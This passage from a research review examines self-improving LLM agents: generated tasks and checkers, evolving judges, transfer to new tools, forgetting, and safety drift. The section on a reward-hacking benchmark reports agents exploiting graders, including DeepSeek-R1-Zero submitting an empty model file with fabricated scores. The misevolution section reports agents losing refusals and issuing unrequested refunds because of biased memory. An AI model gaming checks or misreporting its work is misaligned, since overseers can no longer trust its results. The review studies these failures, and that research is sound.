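Repeating SEAL's experiment with more seeds would help settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points, researchers would need about five training runs per combination if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about eleven if it is 3. Across the four combinations, that is 20 to 44 training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, expensive but possible for a well-funded lab. The plain GRPO baseline should get enough extra rollouts to match the computation that the adaptive parts use.

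A further control would test whether help works better when it responds to the agent's own mistakes. Researchers could record every task and hint that an adaptive system gives one agent, then train a second agent, with a different seed, on the same tasks and hints in the same order, regardless of its mistakes. If the second agent did equally well, a fixed schedule would be enough, and one adaptive run could supply the schedule for many later agents. If the first agent did better, and its lead grew with longer training, that would be strong evidence for adapting both.

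## Can a system trust tasks and rewards it makes itself?

The comparisons of joint and single adaptation scored agents on benchmarks built by people. During training, though, many adaptive systems rely on tasks, answers and scores produced by a model, and some of these are wrong. Defenders of fixed verifiers argue that training on them can reward nonsense and teach the agent to produce more of it. Defenders of joint adaptation reply that a system can remove enough of the bad tasks by running each one before using it and discarding those that are too easy or too hard. Both sides accept that some generated tasks are broken and disagree mainly about whether automatic checks can find them.

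### Why a difficulty filter doesn't test validity

Suppose a model writes a calendar task along with a faulty checker that passes half of all attempts at random. With eight rollouts, the chance of getting between two and six successes is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 8 + 8 + 1}{2^8} \approx 0.93,$$

where the numerator counts the ways to get zero, one, seven or eight. A filter that keeps tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, the band in RLAnything's acceptance rule, would therefore keep this task 93% of the time. It would keep a sound task that the agent solves 20% of the time only about half the time, because eight attempts at it often produce one success or none.

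Testing the task on a stronger model may not help either. If the test requires only one success in 16 attempts, a checker that passes answers at random will almost certainly pass at least one.

A difficulty filter can increase the share of broken tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a generator's tasks have random checkers, and the filter keeps 93% of those but only 20% of the sound tasks, because most of the sound ones are too easy or too hard. About a third of the training set would then have random checkers. A generator rewarded for success rates near 50% would also have a reason to write more tasks with random checkers.

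A checker that gives random rewards mostly wastes computation, because the rewards don't depend on what the agent does and the updates cancel on average. A wrong answer key can do more damage. If the agent never gives the key's wrong answer, every attempt fails and the filter discards the task. But if the agent sometimes makes the same mistake as the task writer, its success rate may fall within the range the filter accepts, and training will reinforce the mistake. This is especially likely when copies of one model write and solve the tasks.

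### When the majority vote is wrong

The clearest measurements of wrong labels come from mathematics. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a base model without any outside questions or answers. One copy, the challenger, writes questions. The other, the solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger earns

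$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its answers matched the label.

This filter has the same weakness as the 20–80% band. A yes-or-no question that the solver answers by guessing would pass 89% of the time. *R-Zero* defends the filter as a rough quality check because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Removing the filter lowered the solver's average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to agents that use tools, criticizes the reward for measuring how confused the solver is, since a confusing problem may not teach the solver anything about using tools.

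The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model over four rounds. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, from Gemini. All figures are percentages.

| Round | Solver's average on math benchmarks | Correct labels, by GPT-4o | Correct labels, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
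| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2 |

GPT-4o answered 200 questions from each round, so the fall from 79% to 63% is too large to be due to chance. The true level is less certain, because the two reference models' figures differ by 8 to 14 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions, and a fixed copy of the solver dropped from 59% on the first round's questions to 47% on the third's. But a growing number of questions with no correct answer would produce the same pattern.

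The solver gained 6.5 points over three rounds, even though a third to a half of the labels were wrong by the third. This is some evidence for joint adaptation, but 5.5 of those points came in the first round, when the labels were best, and the solver lost 2.5 points in the fourth.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of this decline, because their smallest model peaked in the first round, with about 71% of its labels correct, while the 4B model was still improving with 49% correct. However, the smallest model's score barely moved in the second round, from 27.39 to 27.15, and clearly dropped only in the third, when 51% of its labels were correct, which weakens the contrast with the 4B model. The 4B model still tolerated at least as many errors in that round, so label accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a model trained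 only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases.

Using one set of weights for both roles made the labels worse. Measured against Gemini's answers, label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.6% by the third round, and the solver's score declined after the first round. The team suspects that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to write only tasks that a program can check. *Absolute Zero* (2025) restricts its tasks to code, where running a program can establish the answer. In its own comparison, *R-Zero* scored 1 to 3.5 points higher than *Absolute Zero* on math with the two Qwen models. But *R-Zero* trained on math questions and *Absolute Zero* on code, so the result isn't evidence that voted labels are as good as verified ones.

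### How many generated tasks are broken

Teams that have audited the tasks their systems generated found most of them usable. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), 8 of 144 sampled tasks were invalid, mainly because the request was ambiguous, information was missing or the software lacked a necessary function. *X-Coder* (2026) audited 150 programming tasks and found that 90.0% were well defined, but only 87.3% had a correct reference solution. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, audited 100 open-ended tasks and found that two were underspecified and four had faulty scoring criteria.

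A training run could probably tolerate error rates this low if the errors were unrelated, but often they are related. In *X-Coder*, 94% of the incorrect test labels had the same fault, an empty expected output. This made them easy to filter out, but an agent trained on them could have learned that returning nothing is often correct.

Judging rollouts is harder than writing valid tasks. In *AgentSynth* (2025), the automatic verifier agreed with human judgment on 88% of 100 sampled tasks. The judge in the computer-use study had a similar overall agreement rate, 87.5%, but such figures can be misleading when most attempts fail. With OpenAI's o3, the judge agreed with the reference labels 89.4% of the time, yet only 42.1% of the rollouts it passed were real successes, and it passed half of the real successes. These figures imply that about 9% of the rollouts succeeded, so a judge that failed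 every rollout would have agreed with the labels about 91% of the time. The 42.1% matters more for training because it means more than half of the rewarded rollouts were failures.

### Varied wording, repeated skills

Valid tasks can still make a poor curriculum if they all exercise the same skill. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that this can happen because a model that keeps sampling its own most likely outputs tends to produce clean, familiar problems and few of the rarer, more demanding ones.

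R-Zero's repetition penalty groups questions in a batch by how many words and phrases they share. A question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25 from a maximum reward of 1. Without the penalty, the solver's math average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, so variety helped. But the penalty can't detect when two calendar tasks test the same skill in different words, and it doesn't compare questions across rounds.

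*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem the "diversity illusion". Its method compares questions by the reasoning skills they require and discourages repetition across rounds. Its solver kept improving for five rounds, whereas R-Zero typically leveled off or declined after three. This supports the idea that a narrowing range of tasks contributes to R-Zero's decline, which wrong labels didn't fully explain.

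Writing tasks during training can also increase variety. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) compared problems from a generator that trained alongside the solver with 6,400 problems generated in advance. The first set was more varied, and the solver learned arithmetic better from it. However, the problems generated in advance were requested 16 at a time and the others one at a time, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result shows that a fixed set of generated tasks can have too little variety from the start.

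### Agents that satisfy the checker and skip the task

Even a valid task trains the wrong behavior if the agent can pass the check without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often tool-using agents do this. Thirteen models, working in a sandbox with a shell and Python, attempted four kinds of multi-step task: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up code and reconstructing missing records. The tasks could be solved honestly, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and separate rules flagged exploits in the agent's logs, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

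In one task, the agent had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up but plausible scores. The submission passed the visible checks and was caught only when a hidden check recomputed the scores. A generated verifier that looked only for a well-formed report would have given it full reward.

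Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but then learned mainly from demonstrations, had a rate of 0.6%. This comparison links reinforcement learning to reward hacking, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, all 13 rates rose, and R1-Zero's reached 22.3%.

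A rate of 13.9% could have a large effect in training. If each attempt at a task had that chance of being an exploit, about 70% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one exploit. If the checker rewarded exploits and the agent couldn't solve the task without one, GRPO would reinforce only the exploits.

Thaman tested finished models on fixed tasks, however, so the benchmark doesn't show how often exploits would arise or spread in a loop that generates its own tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The smallest rates are also doubtful. The paper describes 60 steps for each kind of task, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper reports nonzero rates as low as 0.3%. A manual audit of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, which is higher than most of the models' measured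 rates.

Thaman made the environments harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the files that affected grading, randomizing intermediate outputs and verifying individual steps. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% doesn't match the 4.6% average of the 13 published rates, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The original environments were modeled on common human-built benchmarks, so a verifier isn't secure just because it stays the same. But repairs to such a verifier last, whereas a task generator can write the same weakness into its next checker.

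### What each safeguard catches

Execution checks are the easiest safeguard to apply, but they mainly test whether the software works. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which generates computer-use tasks, 94.5% of the generated checking functions run successfully after several rounds of automatic review and repair, but a function that runs may still check the wrong file. *SKT* (2026) therefore adds a language model that checks each task for missing information and leaked answers.

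*SKT* also compares one attempt with access to the skill a task is meant to require and one without it. This tests validity more directly, because the score should depend on having the skill. A single pair isn't enough, though, because a checker that gave random verdicts would pass the attempt with the skill and fail the other a quarter of the time. With eight pairs, the average difference in score under such a checker would usually be much closer to zero.

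| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the task and its checker | Missing files, crashes, impossible actions | A checker that runs but tests the wrong thing |
| A reference solution | Tasks with no route to a passing result | A wrong solution, an ambiguous request, other valid answers |
| A held-out evaluator | Behavior that pleases only the training judge | Mistakes that both judges share |
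| Fixed anchor tasks with trusted answers | An agent or judge that gets worse on familiar cases | Faults in new tasks unlike the anchors |
| A human audit | Ambiguity, unfair criteria, unexpected exploits | Rare faults, and faults that appear after the audit |

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) checks each rollout with generated code, a language model that reads the rollout's record, and an agent that inspects the environment before and after. Disagreements among these checkers show which ones need revision. The inspecting agent is expensive to run, so the system uses it only while creating tasks. It therefore wouldn't catch an exploit that the trained agent discovers later.

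Human audits also take a lot of time. One task in *QUEST* can have more than 100 scoring criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code, which take a person over an hour to inspect. Auditing 10,000 such tasks would take five people more than a year. Auditing 100 is practical, but even if all 100 are sound, up to 3% of the rest could still be faulty.

Trusted answers can also help after training on generated tasks. Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on human-labeled math problems and reached an average of 48.99. When they ran two rounds of R-Zero before training on the same problems, the average was 51.34, an advantage of 2.35 points. After three rounds, the advantage shrank to 0.63 points for the 4B model but grew to 3.69 for the 8B model. Generated tasks can therefore be useful preparation even when many of their labels are wrong, but the right time to stop depends on the model.

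### Letting the judge change

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a judge that changes with the agent. In this system, a language model called the meta-agent edits the code and prompts of other agents but not the model weights, and a growing archive stores the results. Each archived version contains agents that do the work, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge it, such as reviewers. Zong and colleagues cite the system as a step toward letting the evolution mechanism itself evolve.

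The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. Within an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and judges all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
2. The search develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known outcomes. For paper reviewers, these are accept or reject decisions on existing papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the evaluator only if it has a better anchor score.
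4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing two judges' scores would make them meaningless.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy. For an evaluator with $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect judgments, it is the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution. A rival that gets five out of five right scores about 0.61, which isn't enough to replace an evaluator that gets 75 out of 100 right and scores about 0.67. The meta-agent can't edit the scoring code or see the validation results that decide replacements.

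The best evidence against keeping the judge fixed comes from paper writing. When Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 validation papers, a rate far above the human acceptance rate for the papers in the dataset. Its verdicts then no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones, just as a GRPO group in which every attempt succeeds provides no signal. Replacing the reviewer avoided this.

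A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the evolving system, compared with 21.8% from a search with a fixed evaluator at about the same search cost. One of the reviewers came from the evolving system, but the gap is similar without it, 42% to 26%. No human reviewed any of the papers, so the evolving system's papers may be better at persuading language models without being better research.

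The anchor also has less control over which reviewers are promoted in these experiments than the basic rule suggests. To counter reviewers' preference for machine-written papers, the system rewards each new reviewer for rejecting generated papers that its predecessor accepted. The resulting reviewer accepts human and machine-written papers at similar rates, but it agrees with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for its predecessor. With this extra reward, a reviewer can be promoted despite doing worse on the anchor. This reward also makes sense only if the generated papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

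In software engineering, the evolving system's coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 21 (75.0%) for the search without an evolving reviewer. Both used GPT-6 Astra. The difference is only two tasks, and each method had only one search.

The reviewer's verdicts probably explain little of even that difference. The reviewer was replaced three times before the search found its best coder, raising its anchor score from 0.03 to 0.22, but reviewers scoring 0.22 or lower accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests. Only the final reviewer, promoted later with a score of 0.48, accepted passing changes clearly more often than failing ones (35.0% versus 20.8%). Iacob and colleagues also report that 83% of the accepted code edits affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared, so attempts to improve the reviewer may have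 helped the coder directly. The anchor kept weaker reviewers from taking over, but for most of the search the reviewers it selected couldn't judge the coder's new work.

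## Do the gains carry over to new tools and changed conditions?

An agent can train on sound tasks with a reliable checker and still learn habits that work only in its training environment. The calendar agent might later have to use another company's calendar with different tool names and rules, work without the hints it read in training, or handle an update to the calendar it already knows. An agent that handles one of these changes may still fail on another, so each needs its own test.

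### New tools and domains

Lu and colleagues trained agents on 400 BFCL v3 tasks with Environment Tuning, then tested them on the web search and memory tracks of BFCL v4 and on the agent tasks of ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent, with arrows pointing from the rate before Environment Tuning to the rate after it. All the models except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned tool use from demonstrations, and the last two in the table had no further training.

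| Model | Web search | Memory | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 → 15.00 | 15.91 → 18.06 | 1.65 → 4.17 |
| ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B | 9.00 → 14.00 | 22.80 → 19.57 | 8.34 → 15.00 |
| watt-tool-8B | 4.00 → 8.00 | 13.33 → 19.35 | 2.50 → 7.50 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 5.00 | 13.33 | 1.65 |
| BitAgent-8B | 4.50 | 10.32 | 5.00 |

Training on synthetic demonstrations mostly failed to transfer to other tests, but Lu and colleagues' description of a "dramatic performance collapse" is too strong. Their main example is xLAM-2-8B, which scores 70.50% on multi-turn BFCL v3 and 5.00% on web search. Web search is a much harder test for these models, and untrained Llama also drops, from 5.48% to 1.00%. It is fairer to compare models on the same test. All four demonstration-trained models beat untrained Llama on web search, but three of the four fall below it on memory.

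Environment Tuning changes the ranking only on web search, where the Llama agent trained with it, without demonstrations, beats every model trained only on demonstrations. ToolACE-2 without Environment Tuning has the best memory score in the table and beats that Llama agent on ACEBench.

Nearly all of the web search gain comes from the half of the test where search results include short excerpts. The three agents gained 23, 10 and 10 points in that half, and changed by +5, 0 and −2 points in the half without excerpts. An agent can sometimes read an answer straight from an excerpt, but without excerpts it has to open pages to find it. The training probably taught the agents more about calling a search tool properly than about doing research.

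These results favor practice in an improved environment over imitation, at least for web search. They can't show whether improving the environment made a difference, because Lu and colleagues didn't run the same tests on an agent trained with plain reinforcement learning.

*SEAL* makes that comparison. It trains Qwen2.5 agents on BFCL v3, then tests them on BFCL v4 and τ²-bench without further training. Each cell gives success rates in percent for the untrained model, plain GRPO and SEAL, in that order.

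| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 web search | 0.00 → 0.50 → 2.00 | 6.50 → 7.50 → 9.50 |
| BFCL v4 memory | 9.38 → 11.26 → 15.26 | 11.83 → 13.02 → 15.92 |
| τ²-bench retail | 5.26 → 6.14 → 8.77 | 16.67 → 19.30 → 26.32 |
| τ²-bench airline | 14.00 → 16.00 → 16.00 | 20.00 → 20.00 → 22.00 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 9.65 → 9.65 → 10.52 | 11.67 → 12.28 → 14.04 |
| τ²-bench average | 9.64 → 10.60 → 11.76 | 16.11 → 17.19 → 20.79 |

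Excluding averages, SEAL beats plain GRPO in nine of ten comparisons and ties in the other. This is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be, because each method was trained only once per model, and a single run that happened to produce a good agent could account for several of the wins.

The margins are also small in absolute terms. The trained agents' scores are consistent with test sets of 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. If those counts are right, SEAL's 7B agent completed eight more retail tasks, one more airline task and two more telecom tasks than the plain GRPO agent. Its 3.6-point lead on the τ²-bench average has a standard error of about 3.6 points if the two scores are independent, before counting variation between training runs.

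The agents improved much less on new benchmarks than on the one they were trained on. SEAL's 7B agent gained 26.25 points on BFCL v3, the training benchmark, but only 4.68 on τ²-bench, where it still fails about four out of five tasks. Plain GRPO gained 16.75 points on BFCL v3 and about one point on each of the new benchmarks. This is mild evidence that adapting both the policy and the environment transfers better than adapting the policy alone. There is no similar evidence that it transfers better than Environment Tuning, because SEAL didn't include that method in these tests and the two papers report transfer for different models.

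RLAnything tests a milder change. Wang and colleagues held back two categories of OSWorld task, those in the Chrome browser and those that need several applications, and trained on the rest, so the agent met new kinds of task on the same sort of desktop. For ALFWorld they used the benchmark's standard second test set, which puts familiar chores in new rooms. This set wasn't harder for the untrained agent, which scored 44.9% on it and 39.0% on the ordinary test set.

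| What changes during training | OSWorld, new categories | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1 | 44.9 |
| Agent | 19.8 | 59.3 |
| Agent and reward model | 20.0 | 61.8 |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 21.3 | 63.6 |

Training the agent alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained on OSWorld and 14.4 of the 18.7 gained on ALFWorld, or 70% to 80% of each gain. Adapting the tasks adds 1.3 points on OSWorld and 1.8 on ALFWorld. With 139 and 134 test tasks, that is about two more tasks solved on each benchmark.

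The benefit of adaptation is also smaller on tasks unlike those used in training. Adapting the reward model and the tasks together added 3.8 and 9.1 points on familiar tasks, but 1.5 and 4.3 on unfamiliar ones. On ALFWorld, the gain from training the agent alone didn't shrink. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that adaptive training is especially good at producing general skills.

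### Working without the hints

An agent can come to depend on hints because training rewards any habit that works while the hints are present. Suppose the tool adds "check the date of the event first" whenever the calendar agent fails to move an event. The agent might learn to check the date after a failed edit, or it might learn to do whatever the message suggests. Both habits earn the same reward in training, so GRPO reinforces either one, but only the first helps once the message is gone.

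A proof in the SEAL paper clarifies what can be guaranteed. Its hints are always additions to the original observation, so an agent with hints could simply ignore them and behave as it would have without them. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ that sees only the original observations, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is a policy that also sees the hints, then

$$\sup_{\tilde{\pi}} J(\tilde{\pi}) \ge \sup_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

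Adding hints therefore can't lower the best achievable reward in training, but a policy that scores well with hints may score badly without them. The paper states this limit and treats performance without hints as an experimental result.

That result is fairly encouraging. Even the 7B agent that trained with SEAL's fixed interface and uniform weighting beat plain GRPO by 4 points after the interface was removed. In one example, the full SEAL agent gets the flight tool's bare "no route" error, looks up the airport codes, tries again and finds the fare, while the untrained model gives up. The hints encourage this kind of recovery, and here the agent manages it without one. But the researchers picked the example to illustrate success, and they don't show how the plain GRPO agent handled the same task.

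SEAL's agents may also have had little chance to become dependent on the adaptive hints, which rarely appeared in the run logged in detail. Environment Tuning relies more heavily on hints, and its score rose by almost five points in the final stage, when the hints were off. Training a control agent for the same number of additional steps with the hints still on would show whether that gain came from removing the hints or from the extra training.

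RLAnything can fade hints task by task. Its rewriting model adds them to desktop tasks that the agent usually fails and can remove them once the agent usually succeeds, which follows the agent's progress more closely than a fixed final stage does. Wang and colleagues don't compare this with leaving the hints in place, so its effect on the agent's dependence on hints is unknown. The closest comparison is from Self-Guide, which faded a reward rather than a hint. Its WebShop agent did about three points better when its self-written bonus faded out before the end of training.

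Another solution is to never show the agent the help. RSD gives hindsight only to the teacher, so the student learns to act from ordinary observations throughout training. This is an advantage for the policy-only approach, but nobody has tested RSD against faded hints on the same tasks.

Researchers could measure an agent's dependence on hints directly, with little extra work, by testing each saved version with and without hints and checking whether the gap in scores widens during training. Neither SEAL nor Environment Tuning reports both scores for the same agent.

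### When the environment changes after training

An agent's environment can also change while its task stays the same. Even a small change can undo much of the gain from training. In the ALIGN experiments, a trained ALFWorld agent's success rate fell by more than half when the prompt format changed.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, test agents on a series of such changes. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has three parts:

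- Terminal-Bench-Evo turns 89 command-line tasks into chains of four or five versions, 441 in total. The goal stays the same, but file paths, commands, software versions or permissions change. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, while the deployment method, the folder and the rules about branches change around it. Each version keeps the earlier changes unless a new one replaces them.
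- SWE-Chain-Evo follows the real history of 12 software repositories through 50 chains of 5 to 15 updates. After each step, the benchmark applies the developers' own update instead of the agent's, so one failure doesn't spoil the code for the next task.
- PersonaMem-Evo asks 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users whose preferences shift over long conversations. One user enjoys hard hikes, gives them up after an injury, and later takes up gentle walks.

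The table shows average results for eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Step accuracy is the share of individual tasks solved. Chain accuracy for terminal tasks and preferences is the share of chains with no mistakes. For software, it is the share of a chain that the agent completes before its first failure. The last two columns show results with EvoMem added, a memory method from the same paper.

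| Test | Step accuracy | Chain accuracy | Step, with EvoMem | Chain, with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 21.5 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Software | 27.9 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 43.2 |

Chain accuracy would be lower than step accuracy even if the environment never changed, because it requires several successes in a row. If an agent had an independent 43.6% chance of solving each terminal task, it would complete a chain of five only 1.6% of the time. The actual figure is higher, at 21.5%, because an agent that can solve one version of a task can often solve the others. Xu and colleagues interpret the drop from step to chain accuracy as evidence that agents struggle when environments keep changing. To isolate the effect of change, researchers would need to compare these chains with repeated attempts at the original tasks.

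Chain accuracy can rank models differently from average task accuracy. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of terminal tasks but only 31.8% of the chains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53.8% of the tasks and 39.3% of the chains. Someone who needs a workflow to keep working through several updates might reasonably prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite its lower average.

EvoMem changes the agent's stored text but not its weights, so it is a policy-only method. When a rule changes, an ordinary memory overwrites the old version, while EvoMem keeps both versions and records the reason and evidence for the change. The agent can retrieve this record when it seems relevant. If the calendar agent learns that large rooms now need approval, it can still retrieve the old rule, which helps if another office hasn't adopted the new one.

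The largest gains are on terminal tasks, where GPT-5.5's chain accuracy rose from 31.8% to 45.5%. However, the terminal agent had no lasting memory before, so some of this gain may come from having any memory at all. The preference test is a cleaner comparison because its agent already had a memory. EvoMem raised step accuracy on that test by an average of 1.7 points, but GLM-5.1 did worse with it. Old information can also mislead the agent, as when GPT-5.5's accuracy on questions about how a preference had developed fell from 50.9% to 46.6%.

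EvoArena tests ready-made models with and without extra memory, so its results don't show whether any of the three training approaches is better than the others. Joint adaptation could plausibly prepare agents better for later changes, because their environment also keeps changing during training. Testing this would require training agents with each approach on the first version of every task and scoring them on the later versions.

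### What further training can erase

Retraining an agent for a changed environment can damage skills it already has. In the Environment Tuning results, ToolACE-2, which already had some skill with tools, gained 9.19 points on BFCL v3 after training but lost 3.23 points on the memory track. The scores are consistent with a test of 465 questions, so the loss would be 15 questions, or about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

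The Llama agent's results are harder to dismiss. Its average memory score rose, but of the three kinds of memory tested, it improved only with the two that store separate entries. With the one that keeps a running summary, its score fell from 26.45% to 10.32%. If each part has 155 questions, as the percentages suggest, the agent went from 41 correct answers to 16. That drop is nearly four standard errors, though it comes from a single reported agent. EnvFactory's 8B agent also got worse in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, which its average score did not show.

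A common precaution is GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, which should limit how much an update can disrupt existing skills. These results don't show that it works. Environment Tuning used a penalty weight of 0.1, and its Llama agent still lost most of one skill. SEAL used a weight of 0.001, and none of its ten transfer scores fell below the untrained model's. The models and methods differ, so this isn't evidence that a weaker penalty is safer.

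These are also before-and-after measurements around one round of training. A better test would train an agent on one set of tools, then on a second and a third, and retest it on the first set after each round. COvolve does something similar by testing old policies on old levels, but its policies are programs, and it deals with forgetting by keeping all of them. None of the joint methods covered here that update an agent's weights has been tested this way. An agent with frozen weights can't lose skills through further training, but it can still discard a note from its written memory and need it later.

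## What self-improvement does to an agent's safety

Learning can weaken an agent's caution as well as its older skills. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) claim that an agent can become less safe through its own learning even if nobody attacks it, which they call misevolution. The agent might start to carry out requests it used to refuse, or pick up a habit that earns good ratings but harms the people it works for.

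They look for misevolution along four routes: changes to the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the arrangement of model calls that produces an answer). The table shows one result per route as a percentage, where higher is safer. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen 160 requests for malicious code.

| Route | Agent | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
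|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, 7B | Safe responses, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, 480B | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools | Qwen3-235B | Refusals of malicious software | – | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow | AFlow, 72B | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

### Training on self-written tasks

For the model route, Shao and colleagues tested four models from Absolute Zero, which trains on coding tasks it writes itself. All four became less safe on every benchmark. Some of the HarmBench drops are small enough to be chance, but on SALAD-Bench, which has over 21,000 prompts, safe responses fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. The 7B coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards.

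The self-written tasks that the researchers examined were ordinary, harmless coding problems. Fine-tuning the same 7B coding model on its correct solutions lowered its HarmBench score from 70.5% to 52.25%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5%. So neither harmful data nor reinforcement learning is necessary for a model to become less safe. Two of the four models started as base models, which haven't yet learned to behave as assistants and so had less caution to lose. But an assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B also became less safe after AgentGen trained it on planning tasks in generated environments.

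SEAgent, which learns to use desktop software from tasks of increasing difficulty, completed 39.5% of a set of risky computer tasks unsafely before training and 55.3% after. Part of this rise may be due to competence, since an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones, and SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor tripled. Competence doesn't explain why the agent became less likely to refuse, though. The original agent would refuse harmful instructions outright, but the trained one started editing when a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media.

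To reduce the harm, the researchers trained one Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses, which recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost on HarmBench. They consider this insufficient, though the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400. A better reason to doubt the remedy is that they report it only for the model that lost the least on HarmBench.

### A memory that favors refunds

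SE-Agent, a separate system from SEAgent, keeps its weights frozen and records strategies from past attempts. It ran for three rounds on 50 software problems, using Qwen3-Coder-480B. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

An agent can also learn from its memory to please users at someone else's expense. In one test, a customer asks a service agent about the exchange policy. The agent's memory contains past cases in which refunds earned high ratings and explanations earned low ones, so it issues a refund that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues built 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven models made no unsafe choices without the memory, but with it they chose unsafely 71.8% of the time on average. In one run, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14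 cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the test shows that models follow a biased record but not how often an agent would build one. A 100-round simulation in which the agent accumulated its own memories helps fill this gap. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The highly rated refund is a plausible cause, but each check used only ten test questions.

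Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself lowered the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction raised SE-Agent's refusal rate to 66.9% without reducing the number of software problems it solved. In both tests, the instruction recovered about 28% of the lost safety.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the 40-case test with 11 newer models. Averaging its results gives an unsafe rate of 12.5% without the memory, 66.4% with it, and 53.2% after a similar safety instruction. The effect therefore persists in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices in any of the three conditions.

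### Reused tools and rearranged workflows

Shao and colleagues tested self-made tools by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second was similar but sensitive. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients.

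This experiment doesn't compare the agent with one that writes a new tool for the second task, so the result could mean that reuse is dangerous or simply that models often write insecure code. In the 2026 repetition, unsafe rates were zero before self-evolution and 24% to 56% after. But an agent with no stored tools can't reuse an unsafe one, so the zero probably follows from the experiment's design.

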